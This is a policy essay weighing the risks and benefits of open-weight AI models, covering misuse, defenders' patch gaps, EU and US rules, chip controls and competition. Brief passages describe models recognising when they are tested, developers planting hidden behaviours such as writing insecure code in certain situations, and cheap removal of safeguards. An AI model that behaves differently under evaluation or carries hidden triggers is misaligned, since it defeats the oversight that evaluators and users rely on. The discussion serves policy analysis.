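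Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. The warning is right about new models, which may be able to do things that older ones couldn't, but it is too strong for models that people have had for years. A long period without a catastrophe does suggest that those models are not enough to cause one.

### What a release changes for good

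Anthropic could apply a new filter to every Fable 5 customer, but Zhipu can't correct, monitor or withdraw the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. AISI describes these options as permanently lost.

Licences don't restore much control. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that the Chinese military used Meta's models, a use that Meta's licence prohibited. They also cite research showing that people can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it for something else. The original model's developer would probably never find out.

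A developer must decide whether to publish a model's weights before it knows everything the model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so tests can miss dangerous abilities. People may also find better ways to use the same weights later. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), engineers credit their success at finding bugs partly to better models and partly to much better techniques for directing them. Attackers can improve their techniques too, so a model that seemed safe at release may be more dangerous a year later.

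Old weights can also become less dangerous as people strengthen their defences. Once everyone has updated a program, a model's skill at attacking the old version is useless. Software companies can sometimes do this in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. A permanent mistake is therefore more worrying in biology than in most cybersecurity.

Keeping a model closed is easier to reverse than releasing it, since the developer can publish it later. Özcan and colleagues propose levels of release, with wider access for models that have better evidence of safety. Delaying release also means that people who would have used the model for good must wait. Özcan and colleagues also point out that when one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another company can release a similar one after barely testing it. One developer's caution then delays misuse only until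 its competitors catch up.

### What open weights offer defenders

Researchers who have the weights can examine a model's internal calculations and repeat each other's experiments without the developer's permission. AISI's transparency team does some work that requires the weights. Independent researchers can also publish results that embarrass the developer without fear that it will cut off their access. They cannot fix every copy of the model, but what they learn can make later models safer.

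Security teams have practical reasons to want open models too. They can use them to investigate an attack without sending confidential files to an AI company, and a provider can't withdraw the model partway through, as happened to users of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June.

Closed providers may also block defenders. A request to find a flaw looks much the same whether the person wants to repair the software or attack it, so a strict filter refuses some legitimate requests. According to Baptista and Chen, Zhipu argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, not just a limited number of closed-model companies. Zhipu benefits from this argument, but many important programs do depend on a few volunteers, who are unlikely to be among the first to get access to restricted models.

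Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Whether it helps them more than attackers depends partly on when each group gets access. If both get it on the same day, attackers need to find only one useful flaw, while defenders have to fix them all and get users to install the fixes. Early access lets defenders start that work before attackers have the model.

Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing used a model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable one. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

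Mozilla's optimism is easier to share for a browser with a large security team than for software that nobody maintains. After defenders find a flaw, they also have to fix it, and their customers have to install the fix. Suppose defenders find a flaw one month after a closed model appears, take two months to fix it, and their customers take another five to install the fix. The customers are then protected after eight months, so if an open model catches up after six, attackers have two months to exploit the flaw.

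Publishing a fix can even make things worse for a while. In *The Epoch Brief* for 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe how Epoch researchers tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The full study, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), found that the model could turn these fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. The researchers worked offline, so they put no real users at risk. They could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome.

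The clearest use of a six-month lead is therefore to shorten the delay between writing a fix and installing it. Software companies can release updates sooner after publishing the changes, and customers can install those updates automatically. Organisations can also disconnect equipment they no longer need, restrict who can reach the rest, and practise recovering from an attack. These measures also work against attackers who use closed models.

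In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets this as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from people who would misuse them. That may be true of abilities that open models already have. But closed models' lead in newer abilities still gives defenders some time to prepare, though much less if they can't access those models or if their equipment, like many home routers, is rarely updated.

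## Whether policy should act on weights or on what surrounds them

Governments that worry about open models may want to prevent misuse, or to stop a few companies from controlling AI. They can act in six places, and a rule that helps with one aim often does not help with the other.

| Where the rule acts | Main aim | Whom it reaches | What it misses once weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of weights | Less misuse | Developers, before they publish | Copies people already have, and developers in other countries |
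| Model hubs and hosts | Less misuse | Sites that share models, and companies that run them for others | Copies that people pass on privately and run themselves |
| Computing power | Less misuse, by slowing new models | Chip makers, data centres and developers | Existing models, which need far less computing to run than to train |
| Deployers | Less misuse and less foreign dependence | Businesses and public bodies | People who use a model in secret |
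| Data | Less concentration and surveillance | Companies that hold the data | Whatever the model has already learned |
| Distribution | Less concentration | Owners of phones, app stores and messaging apps | Very little, because these companies can't hide |

Step 5 of the argument implies that governments should ignore the release of weights and focus on deployers, data and distribution. That is a sensible way to address concentration, since the companies that own those assets are few and easy to find. But it is poorly suited to preventing misuse, because a government has only one developer to deal with before a release and has to find each wrongdoer separately afterwards.

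### Release rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has since August 2025 required developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers that release their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties. These developers lose the exemption if they make money from the model, as Qiu and colleagues point out.

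Kimi K3 probably does not qualify, because Moonshot's licence adds conditions for large hosting companies. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 exclude licences that add conditions for users above a certain size.

The exemption also does not apply to the most powerful models. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for each token. With about 104 billion active parameters, K3 would pass that threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for Kimi K2, a much smaller model, so K3 probably passed the threshold.

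A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it emphasises safeguards and documentation before release because open models are hard to monitor afterwards. The French developer Mistral reportedly committed to the code, but Meta refused to sign it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model also becomes its legal developer if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original training. Cursor would easily meet that threshold with Composer 2.5 if it used nearly six times as much computing as Moonshot had. A person who removes a model's safeguards would not. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing them from Zhipu's latest model at a few thousand dollars, while a third of the training cost would be about $1.9 million even for a model that cost only $5.6 million to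 train. The threshold sensibly exempts small businesses that fine-tune a model for their own work, but also the people most likely to make a model dangerous.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining developers in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such fines are a serious threat to Google or Meta, but a weaker one to a developer with no business in Europe, whose weights Europeans can download anyway.

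### From open models to Chinese models in the United States

In 2023 President Biden ordered safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI. In 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on open weights. According to Lee and colleagues, the report supported open models and recommended that the government gather evidence in case it later needed to intervene. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July his administration's AI plan encouraged open models.

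The NTIA was writing before DeepSeek R1, and by the summer of 2026 the argument was mostly about China. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, describes growing speculation in July that the Trump administration might restrict open models. The companies tried to prevent such restrictions with an open letter that month. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

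*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US government had not imposed a general ban on these models by mid-October. The government had also not responded to the accusations of distillation by adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. Zhipu was already on the list. That makes it harder for Zhipu to buy American technology, but it didn't stop the company from publishing GLM-5.3 or Americans from downloading it.

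On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of an investigation that began in April. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) covers where the models came from, how American companies acquired them and whether the United States offered a good alternative. The chairs concluded that the United States offered none at the price and quality businesses wanted.

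The chairs' report has no legal force. It makes twelve recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include an American programme to build open models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and a ban on using Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The chairs also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

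The list would solve a real problem, since buyers of Composer 2 were not told at launch that it came from a Chinese model. The chairs' comparison with Huawei is less convincing. American phone companies installed Huawei's equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later created a $5 billion programme to remove it. But IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, which had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, expected to need six months to replace one of them and could drop most of the others almost immediately. Switching models in this way is much easier than removing thousands of radios.

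Rules for deployers, such as a requirement to file a bill of materials, also have no effect on criminals, who will ignore them. The chairs cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks in the autumn.

Businesses that benefit from cheap models oppose restrictions on open weights. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance argued on 2 December that industries of all kinds benefit from these models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights, a legal protection from liability for those who meet certain conditions. It could persuade more American companies to publish weights, but if the conditions were easy to meet, it would also give them less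 reason to check what they were publishing.

### The same weights abroad and at home

Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. It runs them on servers in the United States and pays Alibaba nothing.

Taboga argues that policy should treat local hosting differently from a foreign remote service, which exposes a customer's data to the provider and the provider's government. Running the same weights on trusted domestic machines avoids this exposure, unless the surrounding software sends the data elsewhere. The House committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces this risk.

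Some existing restrictions follow the distinction between weights and what surrounds them better than others. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar ban that July. In the United States, the No Adversarial AI Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from companies in adversary countries, with some exceptions, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026. A rule based on the developer's nationality treats a Chinese company's chatbot and a copy of Qwen run by an American company alike, although only the chatbot lets the Chinese developer see users' conversations.

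The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* warns that China's open models could help it collect valuable data that American developers could not easily replicate, from factories, robots and laboratories. But Airbnb's copy of Qwen gives Alibaba no such data. Restricting remote services could therefore keep American data from Chinese developers without stopping anyone from using their weights.

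However, hosting a model locally does not make it trustworthy. Its developer could have trained it to write insecure code in certain situations, or to give slanted answers on certain subjects. The House committees warn that ordinary tests may miss such behaviour. Disconnecting the model from the internet would stop it from sending out secrets, but it could still give bad advice.

This is the best argument for banning Chinese weights even on American machines, but its strength depends on what the model is used for. A hidden fault in software that controls a power station could do a great deal of damage, unlike a slanted summary of a complaint about a holiday flat. Taboga wants governments to distinguish sensitive uses from ordinary business, and verifiable technical risks from a wish to protect domestic companies. A broad ban would deny Western businesses cheap models and reduce the pressure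 on American developers to lower their prices.

### Model hubs, hosts and rented machines

Governments can also act on the companies between a developer and its users. Lee and colleagues cite Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, who see model hubs such as Hugging Face as possible places to regulate, provided that outside experts help the hubs make fair decisions.

A hub can remove a dangerous model, but it can't stop people from sharing the file directly. The leaked Llama weights, for example, first spread from the message board 4chan as a torrent, which users download from one another's computers, so there was no central copy to delete.

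Hosting companies have more control because they see each request. A government could require the companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to filter requests for help with attacks and report suspicious customers. If the filters were as good as those on closed models, open models on commercial hosts would be about as well protected against misuse. The requirement would also raise the hosts' costs and reduce customers' privacy.

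A wrongdoer could instead rent an empty server. Eight B300 chips, enough to hold K3, rent for about $40 an hour at the price used earlier. The company that owns the machine knows who is paying but usually not what the model is writing. Identity checks on customers who rent that much computing would deter some people, though not those with stolen identities or their own machines. Smaller models run on a gaming card, with no intermediary.

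### Chips and future releases

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if they target the right things. Computing power is an obvious target, because a developer needs thousands of chips to train its next model.

Chinese developers had been getting around American controls by using Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. Since 19 November 2026, the US government has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* urges Congress to go further and let BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, restrict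 cloud access as it does exports. In early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun (2026).

The effect on open models could be large. Unnamed sources told The Business Times (2026) that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. If each release starts out three months behind the best closed model, as K3 did, Moonshot's best model would be six months behind on average with six months between releases, and nine months behind with a year between them. Other developers' releases would offset part of this delay, but the rule also applies to other Chinese companies.

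Those three months may help with misuse by giving defenders more time to fix software before attackers get a comparable open model. They may also make concentration worse, because Chinese companies make most of the best open models and closed American developers would face less competition from them.

A tighter chip shortage could even give Chinese developers more reason to publish their weights. As Chan explained, they release weights partly because they lack the chips to serve everyone themselves. A worse shortage would slow their training but make other companies' machines more useful to them.

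On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed restrictions on exporting 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers running restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of Chinese websites, apps and APIs. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and offers simpler licensing for new open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

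Officials could refuse even a simple licence, so the draft could give the government a say over the release of the next Kimi or GLM. The draft has not stopped releases so far. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after it appeared.

### Proposals for spreading the other assets

If power comes from what surrounds the weights, such as data and deployment access, competition policy should try to spread those things more widely. Economists and critics of the industry have suggested several ways to do this.

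Azoulay and colleagues want to make computing, data and safety systems available separately, so that a small company or university can use them without buying everything itself. Their model is an agreement from the late 1990s, which the US National Institutes of Health negotiated with DuPont so that academics could use the company's genetically modified mice under a simple licence. Research agencies could likewise negotiate with AI companies for computing and distribute it as credits. The government could also pay companies for reaching goals such as cheaper fine-tuning, on condition that they publish their methods, much as NASA helped private companies develop rockets.

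These programmes would help researchers, but they are unlikely to create a rival to OpenAI. At $5 an hour per chip, $100 million in credits would pay for about 2,300 chips for a year. Meta planned to have 350,000 by the end of 2024. The programmes' money might also go to the companies whose power they are meant to reduce. Lee and colleagues cite the research groups AI Now and Data & Society, which made this criticism of an American plan for public AI computing.

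Azoulay and colleagues deliberately chose gentle measures. A government could force leading companies to share their models or infrastructure, but a company that expects to have to share its next success may invest less in it. Research on innovation suggests that companies invest most when competition is moderate. That is a fair reason for caution, but regulators can't tell from this research whether more competition would increase or reduce investment in AI.

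Azoulay and colleagues think the US government should press for an early Supreme Court decision on whether developers may use copyrighted works as training data without permission. Certainty would help investors, but a decision in favour of copyright owners would help large companies most, since they can afford the licences.

Widder, Whittaker and West put more emphasis on enforcing antitrust and privacy law. Antitrust action can open a channel that a large company has closed, as the European Commission did with WhatsApp. Privacy law can limit how much personal data companies collect, which open weights do not. But strict privacy rules can favour companies that already have large collections of data and many lawyers, and Europe's privacy law did increase concentration among suppliers of web services. Antitrust cases can also be very slow, and Google was still appealing its 2018 Android fine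 seven years later.

Lee and colleagues concentrate on the software that lets people run models on their own machines. They propose three measures:

- The Federal Trade Commission could use its power to demand information from companies and study how much local AI depends on particular file formats, hubs and chips.
- Developers of models above a certain size could have to supply tested code for at least one type of chip that does not rely on Nvidia's software.
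- The National Science Foundation could pay for the upkeep of programs like llama.cpp, as it already does for other open-source software.

The case for public funding is that llama.cpp's early investors paid to start the project but not to maintain it permanently, and its core team ended up at Hugging Face. But Hugging Face and several chip makers already pay people to maintain llama.cpp, so public money might replace theirs without improving the program. The rule about tested code would make publishing more expensive, and a developer that gains little from publishing might stop.

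Interoperability rules would let people change models without rebuilding everything around them. Azoulay and colleagues suggest standards that make an application work with several companies' models. This would reduce switching costs directly and make open weights a more credible alternative in negotiations. But a leading company could end up steering the standard or the tools needed to use it. For example, the Model Context Protocol is open to everyone, but Anthropic bought the leading supplier of tools for it.

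### The case for waiting

*The Case Against Preemptive Antitrust in the Generative Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* argues that regulators have no good reason to step in yet. It finds that capable newcomers can generally get funding, chips, cloud services, data and models, and that many companies are entering the market. On this view, partnerships between AI developers and technology giants are mostly efficient ways to combine the assets a product needs.

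Moonshot's rise supports this, as does Gans's account of the telephone companies, which regulators spent years restraining before the threat disappeared. But a company can lose its independence in getting an asset. Cursor got the chips it needed by joining SpaceX. Companies like Luzia could reach customers through WhatsApp until Meta changed its terms, and a small company may not survive the months an investigation takes.

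Open weights could themselves be a reason for regulators to wait before intervening. In *A New Measure For GenAI Competition*, which introduces research with Jason Potts on how licences affect competition, Schrepel argues that open models by their nature address most antitrust concerns because outsiders can inspect them and build their own versions. This is plausible for abuses that depend on controlling the model, such as suddenly raising its price. Openness does not help with control over distribution, since Meta's terms for WhatsApp applied to assistants built on open and closed models alike. The argument also requires a truly open licence, which Kimi K3 does not have.

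Another reason for care is that, in theoretical work, forcing developers to open up can backfire in some conditions. Measures that make switching easier carry less of that risk.

### Where safety and competition conflict

Safety rules often have fixed costs. Suppose testing a model before release costs $5 million. That is about 0.04% of the $12 billion a year that OpenAI was earning in mid-2025, but 1.7% of Moonshot's $300 million a year in June 2026. A research institute like Ai2 might decide not to publish its model. Azoulay and colleagues observe that when leading developers set up a joint forum to write safety standards, one could see it either as responsible self-regulation or as a way to make entry harder for everyone else.

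Governments can reduce this conflict by applying the strictest duties only to the most capable models, as the EU does, and by paying for some of the tests. Azoulay and colleagues suggest a public laboratory that would evaluate AI models much as an American energy laboratory measures the efficiency of new solar cells. CAISI and the UK's AISI already test some models. Public testing saves small developers money and makes it harder for large ones to design the tests they must pass. But if a test shows that a model is too dangerous to publish, a small developer may lose its main way of competing, even if the government paid for the test.

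Limits on distillation create a similar conflict. According to Zhou, Anthropic has started to prevent customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. If such measures work, dangerous abilities will take longer to reach open models, but Anthropic's competitors will also take longer to catch up, and customers will have weaker alternatives.

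Sharing assets other than weights more widely can also help wrongdoers. A programme that gives away computing power can check applicants and their plans, and it can cut off anyone who lies. Software that runs models privately on anyone's machine allows no such checks, but that privacy is why a hospital would want it.
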